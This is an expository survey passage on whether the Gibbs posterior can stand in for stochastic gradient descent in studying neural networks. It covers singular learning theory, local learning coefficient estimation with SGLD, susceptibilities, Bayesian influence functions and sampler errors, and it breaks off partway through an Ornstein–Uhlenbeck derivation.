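# The Gibbs posterior as a stand-in for stochastic gradient descent in the study of neural network training: justification and known gaps

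## Stochastic gradient descent, the Gibbs posterior and what it means to swap them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of data. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative, which makes many small corrections to the weights, each computed from a small random sample of the data. The Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over all possible weights that gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. Its definition doesn't involve any training procedure. Researchers who want to know what SGD does often study the Gibbs posterior instead and apply their conclusions to SGD. Whether this is justified depends on the conclusion.

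### Training by stochastic gradient descent

Write $w$ for the weights, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, a number that is large when the network does badly on that example. Training tries to lower the average loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short enough step against it lowers the loss. Computing the gradient exactly takes a pass through all $n$ examples, which is slow. SGD draws a minibatch instead, a random set $S_t$ of $B$ examples, and updates

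$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. On average the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient. At any single step it misses by a random amount, the gradient noise, which has mean zero and, for minibatches much smaller than the dataset, covariance close to $C(w)/B$, where

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(w)\nabla\ell_i(w)^\top - \nabla L(w)\nabla L(w)^\top .$$

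This matrix $C$, the gradient noise covariance, measures how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another, and along which directions in weight space. A larger minibatch shrinks the noise, and a smaller learning rate shrinks its effect on the weights. But the shape of the noise depends on the data and the network, and it can change as the weights move.

If the learning rate stays constant, the noise keeps the weights from settling. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) divide such a run into three phases. The first is a search, about which they think little can be said in general. In the second, the weights are near a local optimum but the average gradient still outweighs the noise, so they move fairly directly downhill. In the third, the average gradient is small and the noise makes the weights wander around the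 optimum. The run can then approach a stationary distribution, meaning a distribution over weights that further training steps leave unchanged. The weights still move at every step, but the share of time they spend in each neighbourhood no longer changes. Mandt and his co-authors worked out this distribution for a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, where it is Gaussian.

### The Gibbs posterior and its temperature

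The Gibbs posterior has the density

$$p_\beta(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-n\beta L(w)}\,\varphi(w), \qquad Z = \int e^{-n\beta L(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data arrive (often a broad Gaussian), $\beta > 0$ is the inverse temperature, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the posterior. The empirical posterior uses the loss on the $n$ examples at hand, as above. The population posterior uses the expected loss over the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that loss, but most of the theory is stated in terms of it.

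At $\beta = 1$ the formula can turn into ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose the network outputs a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$ for each possible label $y$ of an input $x$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, $\ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. Then $nL(w)$ is a sum of negative logarithms, and exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{-nL(w)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

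The right-hand side is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels given the weights. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood by the prior and dividing by a normalising constant gives the posterior. For any other $\beta$, the likelihood is raised to the power $\beta$, so the distribution is also called a tempered posterior.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the Gibbs posterior favors weights with lower loss. If two settings of the weights have equal prior density and losses that differ by 0.01, with $n = 1{,}000$, then at $\beta = 1$ the better setting has a density $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as high. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e$, which is less than three. The posterior approaches the prior as $\beta$ falls to zero and concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss as $\beta$ grows without limit. Since $n$ and $\beta$ enter the formula only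 as a product, increasing $n$ has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, build a measure of model complexity on this correspondence between sample size and inverse temperature, while conceding that it is "just a pattern matching exercise" between two old subjects. In the form $e^{-L/T}$, the symbol $T$ stands for $1/(n\beta)$, but some papers use it for $1/\beta$, which is $n$ times larger.

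The formula contains no learning rate, minibatch size, starting point or number of steps, so anyone who replaces SGD with the posterior has to explain how these are treated. Usually $\beta$ accounts for the learning rate and minibatch size, and the starting point and number of steps are ignored.

### What "the statistics of SGD" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and a match between the posterior and one of them need not extend to the others.

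The distribution of SGD can mean the distribution of weights that a single run visits after it gets near a minimum. The online tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* illustrates this by fitting a normal distribution to 200 data points with 200,000 SGD steps in minibatches of 10. It discards the first 5,000 steps and plots the density of the rest over the contours of the exact posterior.

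The final weights from many separate training runs can also stand in for samples from the posterior. For each sample size, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari train 100 networks, using four resampled datasets, five train-test splits of each dataset and five random seeds per split. Where the theory calls for an average over the posterior, they average the networks' test losses at their final weights. They report that Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods for sampling from a distribution, gave a comparable estimate.

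The third is the path training takes from the random starting weights, including any plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. Unlike this path, a stationary distribution has no order or direction.

If SGD ran forever at a constant learning rate and could get from any region of weight space to any other, the weights visited by one run and the final weights of many runs would follow the same stationary distribution, whatever the starting point. Real runs stop long before they reach that distribution. Mandt and colleagues note that the time a noisy process takes to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. The weights visited by one run therefore describe only one basin, and the final weights of many runs still depend on where the runs began.

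### Why researchers use the posterior anyway

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) say in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the dynamics of SGD and its relatives are too complex for direct theoretical analysis. They therefore model the learning trajectory as an idealised Bayesian process, derive predictions from it, and test them on networks trained with an ordinary optimiser. The posterior helps because it has an explicit formula that depends only on the loss and the prior, so two researchers with the same data and the same network have the same posterior, even if their training runs differed. Researchers have also proved theorems about it. Several groups have bounded the gap between its training loss and its test loss, and *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) adds a bound for networks large enough to fit their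 training data perfectly. Most important here, there is a theory of how the posterior behaves as $n$ grows.

In some cases the substitution is exact by construction. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) considers gradient descent on the full dataset with weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. The stationary distribution of this process is a Bayesian posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the usual tool for sampling a network's posterior, is based on this idea.

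Ordinary SGD gets its noise from the minibatches, and the literature does not always distinguish it carefully from sampling the Gibbs posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler" and cites Mandt and his co-authors among its sources. It lists three conditions: minibatches are drawn uniformly from the data, they are much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient covariance varies slowly with the weights. None of these conditions determines the shape of the noise, which matters. Mandt and his co-authors also claim less than the citation suggests. They look for the learning rate that brings SGD's stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior, and they describe the method as inexact.

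### Degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

What the posterior looks like near a minimum depends on the curvature there. The Hessian $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a point $w^*$, and near a minimum the loss is approximately

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top A\,(w-w^*).$$

If every eigenvalue of $A$ is positive, the loss rises in every direction from the minimum. Statistical models with this kind of curvature and a single best setting are called regular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows around that setting and approaches a Gaussian, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

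Neural networks have degenerate, or singular, minima, where the Hessian of the loss has at least one zero eigenvalue. In a network with rectified linear units, for instance, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along that direction, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the posterior of models with such minima.

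Its central quantity measures how much room there is near the bottom. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take all the weights near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$, and call their volume $V(\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the volume shrinks like a power,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

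Two losses in a single weight illustrate the definition. For $L(w) = w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The "volume" is the length of this interval, $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $L(w) = w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum. Both losses have a single minimum at zero, but $w^4$ is flatter there. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ its interval is ten times as long, 0.2 compared with 0.02, and this ratio grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

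In a regular model with $d$ weights, each direction contributes one half, so $\lambda = d/2$ at every minimum. A direction along which the loss is exactly constant contributes nothing. The LLC also depends on higher-order terms that the Hessian leaves out, so $\lambda$ can differ from half the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues. For example, the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero, but $\lambda$ is 1/4. Lau and colleagues treat the LLC as a measure of complexity because, close to the minimum, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires about $\lambda$ additional bits of precision in the weights.

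### Free energy: which region the posterior prefers

Suppose weight space divides into regions, each with its own point of lowest loss. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior probability of region $\alpha$ is proportional to the integral of $e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)$ over that region. The free energy $F_n(\alpha)$ is minus the logarithm of this integral, so regions with lower free energy have higher probability.

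Volume scaling gives a rough value. Weights whose loss lies well above the regional minimum by the standard of $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, because the exponential crushes them. Those within about $1/n$ of the minimum contribute roughly $e^{-nL(w_\alpha^*)}$ each, and they fill a volume of order $n^{-\lambda_\alpha}$. Multiply the two, take minus the logarithm, and

$$F_n(\alpha) \approx n\,L(w_\alpha^*) + \lambda_\alpha \log n .$$

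Free energy is approximately the number of examples times the lowest loss in the region, plus the learning coefficient times the logarithm of the number of examples. Watanabe proved the rigorous version, which has further terms that grow more slowly or not at all. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. The first grows much faster, so the balance shifts towards fit as data arrive.

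In a hypothetical example, region $a$ has a minimum loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 2$. Region $b$ has a slightly lower minimum loss, 0.09, but $\lambda = 5$.

| Examples $n$ | Free energy of $a$ | Free energy of $b$ | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.0 | $a$ |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 124.5 | $a$ |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 946.1 | $b$ |

At 1,000 examples the worse-fitting region is still about 45,000 times more probable. The better-fitting region overtakes it near 2,300 examples, and the change is abrupt because a region's probability depends exponentially on its free energy. Such a change is called a Bayesian phase transition. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that the formula holds as $n$ goes to infinity, whereas a transition happens at some finite $n$, where the neglected terms may still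 matter. They checked their own case by sampling.

The variable that drives the transition is the number of training examples. The number of SGD steps appears nowhere in the formula.

### Three claims and a probe

The local claim concerns the last phase of a single run: late SGD fluctuates around its minimum as a local posterior does. A local posterior is a Gibbs posterior held near one trained set of weights $w^*$, usually by a Gaussian prior centred there,

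$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where a larger $\gamma$ holds it closer. The claim descends from the work of Mandt and his co-authors. It would fail if the cloud of late weights had a different shape from the local posterior at every choice of $\beta$, for example if it spread widest along directions in which the posterior is narrow.

The endpoint claim is that, across many runs, SGD ends in each region, or at each function, about as often as the posterior weights it. Researchers rely on this claim, often without saying so, whenever they treat a set of trained networks as posterior samples. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) states its results for independent draws from a posterior, and one of its experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset averages eight SGD runs from different seeds. Endpoint frequencies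 would count against the claim if they changed with the starting distribution or the learning schedule in a way that no single posterior could match. The endpoint claim can fail while the local claim holds, since a run may fluctuate as the local claim predicts inside a basin to which the posterior gives almost no weight. The reverse is also possible, because runs whose learning rate falls to zero stop fluctuating but might still end in each region in the right proportions.

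The stage claim, which concerns the path of training, is that stages occur in the same order as the changes in where the posterior concentrates as the data grow. This claim uses sample size in place of training steps, and no theorem links the two. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They hypothesize that the transitions that do occur in training have Bayesian counterparts between the same regions. A recurring transition in training would be evidence against this hypothesis if the posterior never moved between the same two regions, or moved between them only in the opposite direction.

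Using the posterior only as a probe requires much weaker assumptions. A researcher trains a network by any method, samples the local posterior around the result, and treats the samples as a measurement of the loss surface there. The standard estimator of the LLC works this way. When Lau, Furman and their co-authors trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller minibatches or more momentum, they found lower LLC estimates where training ended. SGD determined those endpoints, and the posterior was used only to measure the loss surface around them. This practice therefore doesn't require SGD's fluctuations to match the posterior's. It would be open to objection if the sampler failed to reach the local posterior, or if the estimates missed the true LLC in models where theory supplies it. A subtler difficulty is that the theory assumes $w^*$ is an exact local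 minimum of the population loss, while in practice, as Elliott and Murfet acknowledge, it is wherever the training run stopped.

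## How the posterior is sampled and used in place of training runs

Researchers who use the local posterior begin with an ordinary training run. They save the weights $w^*$ that the run has reached, called a checkpoint, and sample the local posterior around them. On its own, the Gaussian prior centred at $w^*$ would let each weight move about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ from its trained value. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, give two reasons for staying local. Sampling the posterior over the whole weight space is computationally infeasible, and they are interested in "specific neural network checkpoints trained via stochastic optimizers". Neither reason implies that SGD samples the local posterior. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, commit themselves to more, calling the neighbourhood of a checkpoint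 its "local Bayesian model" and studying the network through it. Lee and colleagues go further and use their idealised Bayesian process in place of the whole training trajectory.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{B}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ell_i(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\delta}\;\xi_t ,$$

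where $\delta$ is the step size, $S_t$ is a minibatch of $B$ examples and $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The sum is the minibatch gradient used in SGD. The factor $n\beta/B$ scales it so that its average is $n\beta\nabla L(w_t)$, the gradient of the loss term in the posterior's exponent. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. Together, the two terms in the bracket point towards lower posterior density, so subtracting them moves the weights towards higher density. The injected noise $\sqrt{\delta}\,\xi_t$ keeps the weights from settling at the peak. In the limit of infinitely small steps and exact gradients, the stationary distribution of the weights is the local posterior.

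SGLD closely resembles SGD. With $\eta = \delta n\beta/2$, the gradient part of the SGLD update is an SGD step with learning rate $\eta$. SGLD adds the pull and the injected noise, which has variance $2\eta/(n\beta)$ in every direction, regardless of the weights or the data. The minibatch noise remains, with covariance $\eta^2 C/B$, so its size depends on the direction and on the current weights.

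Halving the step size $\eta$ halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters that of the minibatch noise. The chain therefore approximates the posterior only when the steps are small enough for the injected noise to dominate. In a direction where single-example gradients have variance $c$, the minibatch noise exceeds the injected noise when $\eta > 2B/(n\beta c)$. A chain run at such a step size is partly an SGD run, so if its samples resemble the weights that SGD visits, the resemblance may come from the minibatch noise that both share.

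### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The simplest thing to compute from the samples is how far the loss rises, on average, above its value at $w^*$. The standard LLC estimator multiplies this rise by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(w)\big] - L(w^*)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the local posterior. The two one-weight losses from the previous section show why this recovers the volume exponent. Take $L(w) = w^{2k}$, ignore the Gaussian prior, and write $t$ for $n\beta$. The function $w\,e^{-t w^{2k}}$ is zero at both ends of the line, so its derivative integrates to zero:

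$$\int \left(1 - 2kt\,w^{2k}\right)e^{-t w^{2k}}\,dw = 0 .$$

Dividing by the normalising constant gives $1 = 2kt\,\mathbb{E}[w^{2k}]$, so $t\,\mathbb{E}[L] = 1/(2k)$. This is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$, as before. Raising $t$ moves the samples closer to the minimum, and the average loss falls as $1/t$, so $t\,\mathbb{E}[L]$ stays constant.

For general losses, the match is asymptotic. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large $n$ if $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, the samples come from a bounded neighbourhood, and $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$. The Gaussian prior does not meet the second condition because it has no sharp boundary.

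An LLC estimate can be used as a measurement without assuming any of the three claims about SGD. The endpoint claim is needed, however, to conclude from the ResNet18 estimates that SGD ended at more degenerate points *because* the posterior favours them. Hitchcock and Hoogland mention studies that track the estimate during training, in language models of up to 100 million parameters, and find that it changes when the model's behaviour does. This finding describes the loss surface along the path of training, but calling the changes Bayesian phase transitions also requires the stage claim.

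### Susceptibilities

Samples from the local posterior can also be used to predict how a network would respond to different training data, without training it again. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the data comes from another source, such as computer code in place of general text. The loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old one. Let $g(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and $\langle g\rangle_h$ its average over the posterior for the mixed data. The susceptibility of $g$ is the rate at which this average responds,

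$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle g\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Measuring this directly would mean sampling two posteriors and subtracting two nearly equal averages. A short calculation avoids that. By definition

$$\langle g\rangle_h = \frac{\int g\,e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\varphi\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\varphi\,dw}.$$

Differentiating the exponential in the numerator brings down a factor $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, which contributes $-n\beta\langle g\,\Delta L\rangle$ at $h=0$. The denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle g\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Dividing by $n\beta$,

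$$\chi = -\big(\langle g\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle g\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(g,\Delta L).$$

Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. In practice, one set of samples from the original posterior is enough to estimate how new data changes the average of $g$. If $g$ tends to be high in samples where $\Delta L$ is low, adding the new data raises that average.

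Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The network has two layers of eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head they took $g$ to be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move, and estimated how $g$ responds when single tokens (words or word fragments) are given more weight, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They report that the pattern of responses separates heads with known functions, including the heads that continue a sequence when it occurs a second time. But a single pattern common to all heads accounts for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, which leaves little variance to distinguish one head from another. As a check, they compared the susceptibilities with the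 change in loss after removing a head and found very little correlation, which suggests that the two methods measure different things.

Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to predict which training data would make a rule easier for a transformer to learn, and then tested the prediction. The transformer, with 15 million parameters, learned to generate 16 × 16 grids of varying density in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. Given the part of the grid already generated, some sites must be occupied for a path to be completed. These sites' contribution to the susceptibility was positive at every density and largest in sparse grids, so they inferred that sparse grids make the path rule easier to learn. They retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, and the models trained on sparser data learned the rule faster.

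What such a prediction assumes about SGD depends on the minimum. Elliott and Murfet show that when the Hessian $A$ is invertible and $n\beta$ is large, the derivative of the posterior average approaches

$$-\nabla g(w^*)^\top A^{-1}\,\nabla \Delta L(w^*).$$

This is the rate at which $g$ changes as the minimum moves. It doesn't involve the noise in SGD, so the prediction assumes only that training on the new data would follow the same minimum to its new position. At a degenerate minimum, $A$ has no inverse, and the posterior average depends on how much volume lies along the flat directions. That average describes late SGD only if the local claim holds. Retraining from scratch may end in a different basin, so predicting its result from the posterior requires something like the endpoint claim. Predicting how fast the new run learns requires something closer to the stage claim. The experiment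 with the grids supports one prediction about learning speed in one model.

A susceptibility needs less justification when it is used only to describe the trained network. It then measures how a head's weights and the loss on certain tokens vary together near $w^*$, which is a property of the loss surface at the chosen $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Elliott and Murfet also describe a use beyond description, called patterning. A researcher picks a desired change in the network's components, uses the matrix of susceptibilities to solve for a reweighting of the data that should produce it, and trains on the result. Solving for the reweighting involves inverting the responses, which magnifies errors. An estimation error $e$ in a response of strength $\sigma$ becomes an error of order $e/\sigma^2$ in its inverse, so the weakest responses cause the largest errors unless the researcher damps them.

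### Influence between training examples

The Bayesian influence function applies the same calculation to single examples. Multiply the loss on training example $i$ by a weight, take $g$ to be the loss on another example $j$, and differentiate the posterior average with respect to the weight. At $\beta = 1$ the result is

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\big).$$

A negative value means that training harder on $i$ should lower the loss on $j$. Statisticians have long estimated this effect with the classical influence function, which multiplies two gradients by the inverse Hessian, but that inverse generally doesn't exist for deep networks. People commonly fix this by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that this amounts to the same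 Gaussian pull towards $w^*$ that defines the local posterior. Their covariance agrees with the corrected classical formula to leading order and also includes effects that the quadratic approximation leaves out.

They justify working locally much as Baker and colleagues do, writing that "we are often most interested in the influence local to this final trained model". In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, they found the strongest correlations between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". They also retrained networks on altered data and report that the method predicted the effects about as well as the best classical approximations and often better than strong baselines.

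The correlations between tokens are probe results and would hold even if SGD sampled from nothing like the posterior. The retraining predictions rest on the same assumptions as susceptibilities, but here the authors checked them against real training. Lee and colleagues did a similar check in a small two-layer linear network, retraining it with one example removed at a time. They found a pattern over time like the one from the covariances, but their wider argument that influence changes at Bayesian transitions depends on the stage claim.

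### Errors that come from the sampler

All these tools depend on the samples coming from the local posterior. SGLD samples from it only approximately, and the sampling can fail for reasons unrelated to whether SGD resembles the posterior.

Existing theory gives little assurance that SGLD samples the posterior accurately. Proofs that SGLD converges usually require that the gradient grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this fails for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because the loss with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. The one-weight loss $w^4$ shows how a chain can diverge. Without the pull and the noise, an SGLD step takes $w$ to $w(1 - 2\delta n\beta w^2)$. If $|w|$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{\delta n\beta}$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last. *Linear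 Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that susceptibility estimates converge to their population values even at degenerate minima, as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. The theorem assumes exact posterior samples, and the paper explicitly sets aside the bias of SGLD.

That bias is present even where the chain is stable. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates it for the loss $w^2$. With $a = \delta n\beta/2$, the LLC estimate approaches $1/(2(1-a))$ instead of 1/2, which gives 0.526 at $a = 0.05$ and 0.556 at $a = 0.10$. Running the chain longer doesn't remove the error, because finite steps widen the stationary distribution.

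Since theory gives no guarantee for real networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks, whose exact LLC is known. They tested five samplers on networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did, a significant share of its runs diverged. The variant they recommend uses RMSProp, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. This variant was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and when the step was too large it failed visibly, with estimates far above the theoretical maximum of $d/2$. In a four-layer language model, whose true LLC is unknown, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no warning.

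The benchmark also shows that a sampler's error can depend on the property it is supposed to measure. On smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate minima but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The RMSProp variant gave estimates that were too high at the less degenerate minima. Many applications need only the correct ordering of estimates, which the RMSProp variant preserved better than plain SGLD. However, deep linear networks are only one class of degenerate model, and a sampler that does well on them may still do badly on others.

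A different error arises when $w^*$ isn't a minimum. Suppose the loss near $w^*$ is a plain slope with no curvature. The samples then drift downhill until the pull stops them, their average loss is lower than the loss at $w^*$, and the LLC estimate comes out as

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert\nabla L(w^*)\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

A true local learning coefficient (LLC) cannot be negative, but Cai found negative estimates in five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The estimates were in the negative thousands early in training and became positive only between epochs 8 and 9, where an epoch is one pass through the data.

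One remedy is to measure the loss from a different baseline. Another is to drop the baseline and use the variance of the loss, since $(n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$ also tends to $\lambda$ at a true minimum. But researchers usually evaluate the loss on minibatches, so part of the variance comes from the choice of examples rather than from movement through weight space, and the factor $(n\beta)^2$ magnifies that part. In a test on the loss $w^2$ with $n\beta = 10{,}000$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 per evaluation raised the estimate from about 0.55 to 6.8, even after averaging 64 evaluations at each point. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several minibatches at the same weights, estimates the noise variance from the spread of the results, and subtracts it. This brought the estimate down to 0.58.

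The following averages over the five MNIST networks all come from the same SGLD chains.

| Quantity computed by Cai | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, measured from the checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss, measured from the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss, measured from the lowest loss on the epoch-100 chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
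| Variance of the loss, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance of the loss, corrected for minibatch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two of these quantities rise and three fall, so a researcher who computed only one could have reported that the network was becoming more degenerate or less, depending on which one they chose. At epoch 40, minibatch noise accounts for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The correction removes noise from evaluating the loss, but not the sampler's own bias. Cai doesn't claim that the corrected values are true LLCs, and the preprint covers only one type of network.

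Chains can also be too short. Along a nearly flat direction, only the pull toward $w^*$ brings the weights back, so a chain needs about $2/(\delta\gamma)$ steps before its position stops depending on where it started. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\gamma = 100$, that is 20,000 steps. A shorter chain stays too close to $w^*$, which makes the LLC estimate too low if $w^*$ is a minimum.

Even a long chain usually stays in one basin. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperature, their simulation stayed in one of the two aligned states, and the covariances it produced became very small. The true covariances are large because they include the difference between the two states. They compare this to a local posterior confined to a single basin. Local samples can therefore miss the movement of probability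 between regions that defines a Bayesian transition.

Researchers choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by hand, and both choices change the quantity they are estimating. For the loss $w^2$ with the Gaussian pull included, the exact LLC estimate is $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. Setting $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ both to 1,000 lowers it from 1/2, its value without the pull, to 1/3. For $w^4$ the same settings lower it from 1/4 to about 0.003, because the pull supplies the curvature that the loss lacks. The estimate then barely includes a direction that it should count, and this distortion is worst at degenerate minima, which the estimator was designed for. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a rigorous understanding" of how to set $\beta$ and $\gamma$, though their scores for predicting retraining stayed stable over a wide range of settings. Cai varied the width of the prior by a factor of eight,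 and the corrected variance still fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 cases. The size of the late rise was less stable, ranging from 5.5 with the narrowest prior to 101.1 with one four times as wide.

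## Theory for a single quadratic minimum

Even a perfect sampler for the local posterior would not show whether SGD late in training resembles that posterior. At a minimum with ordinary quadratic curvature, theory can answer this directly, because both distributions are approximately Gaussian with the same centre and can differ only in their covariance matrices. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2016) was the first paper to make this comparison. Mandt and colleagues extended it to momentum, SGLD and averaged weights a year later.

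### The assumptions

The theory assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is an average over $B$ examples, so the central limit theorem makes this plausible when $B$ is large. Smith and Le (2017) checked the assumption in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* for one randomly chosen weight in a small network. The distribution of its gradient over single images had two peaks, while the distribution of averages over 30 images had one slightly skewed peak. They measured this right after initialisation, so it is weak evidence about late training.

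The covariance $C$ of that noise must also stay constant over the region the weights visit. This is a reasonable approximation if the region is small, but it is not exact even for linear regression, where the noise grows with distance from the minimum. *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments* (2026) describes least-squares runs whose stationary distribution is close to a Gaussian but has no finite variance because of rare, very large excursions.

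The learning rate must be small enough for a continuous-time process to replace the discrete steps. The loss must also be quadratic over the region the weights visit, with a positive definite Hessian $A$. The Hessian is not positive definite at degenerate minima, and *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) shows that the spread of the weights there grows with a different power of the learning rate.

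The comparison with the posterior also requires $C$ to have full rank. A covariance computed from $n$ gradients has rank at most $n-1$, so $C$ cannot have full rank when the network has at least as many weights as training examples. Mandt and his co-authors suggest adding a very small amount of isotropic noise, which has equal strength in every direction.

### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

Measure the weights from the minimum, so that the minimum lies at $w=0$ and the gradient is $Aw$. An SGD step is then

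$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta A w_t + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,C^{1/2}\xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The middle term pulls the weights back in proportion to their distance from the minimum, and the last term kicks them in a random direction. If one step counts as one unit of time, the continuous version is

$$dw = -\eta A w\,dt + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,C^{1/2}\,dW ,$$

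where $W$ is Brownian motion. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which also describes a particle on a spring in a fluid that jostles it.

Its stationary distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so only the covariance $\Sigma$ remains to be found. During a short time $dt$, the pull changes the covariance by $-\eta(A\Sigma+\Sigma A)\,dt$ and the noise adds $(\eta^2/B)\,C\,dt$. At stationarity the two changes cancel, which gives

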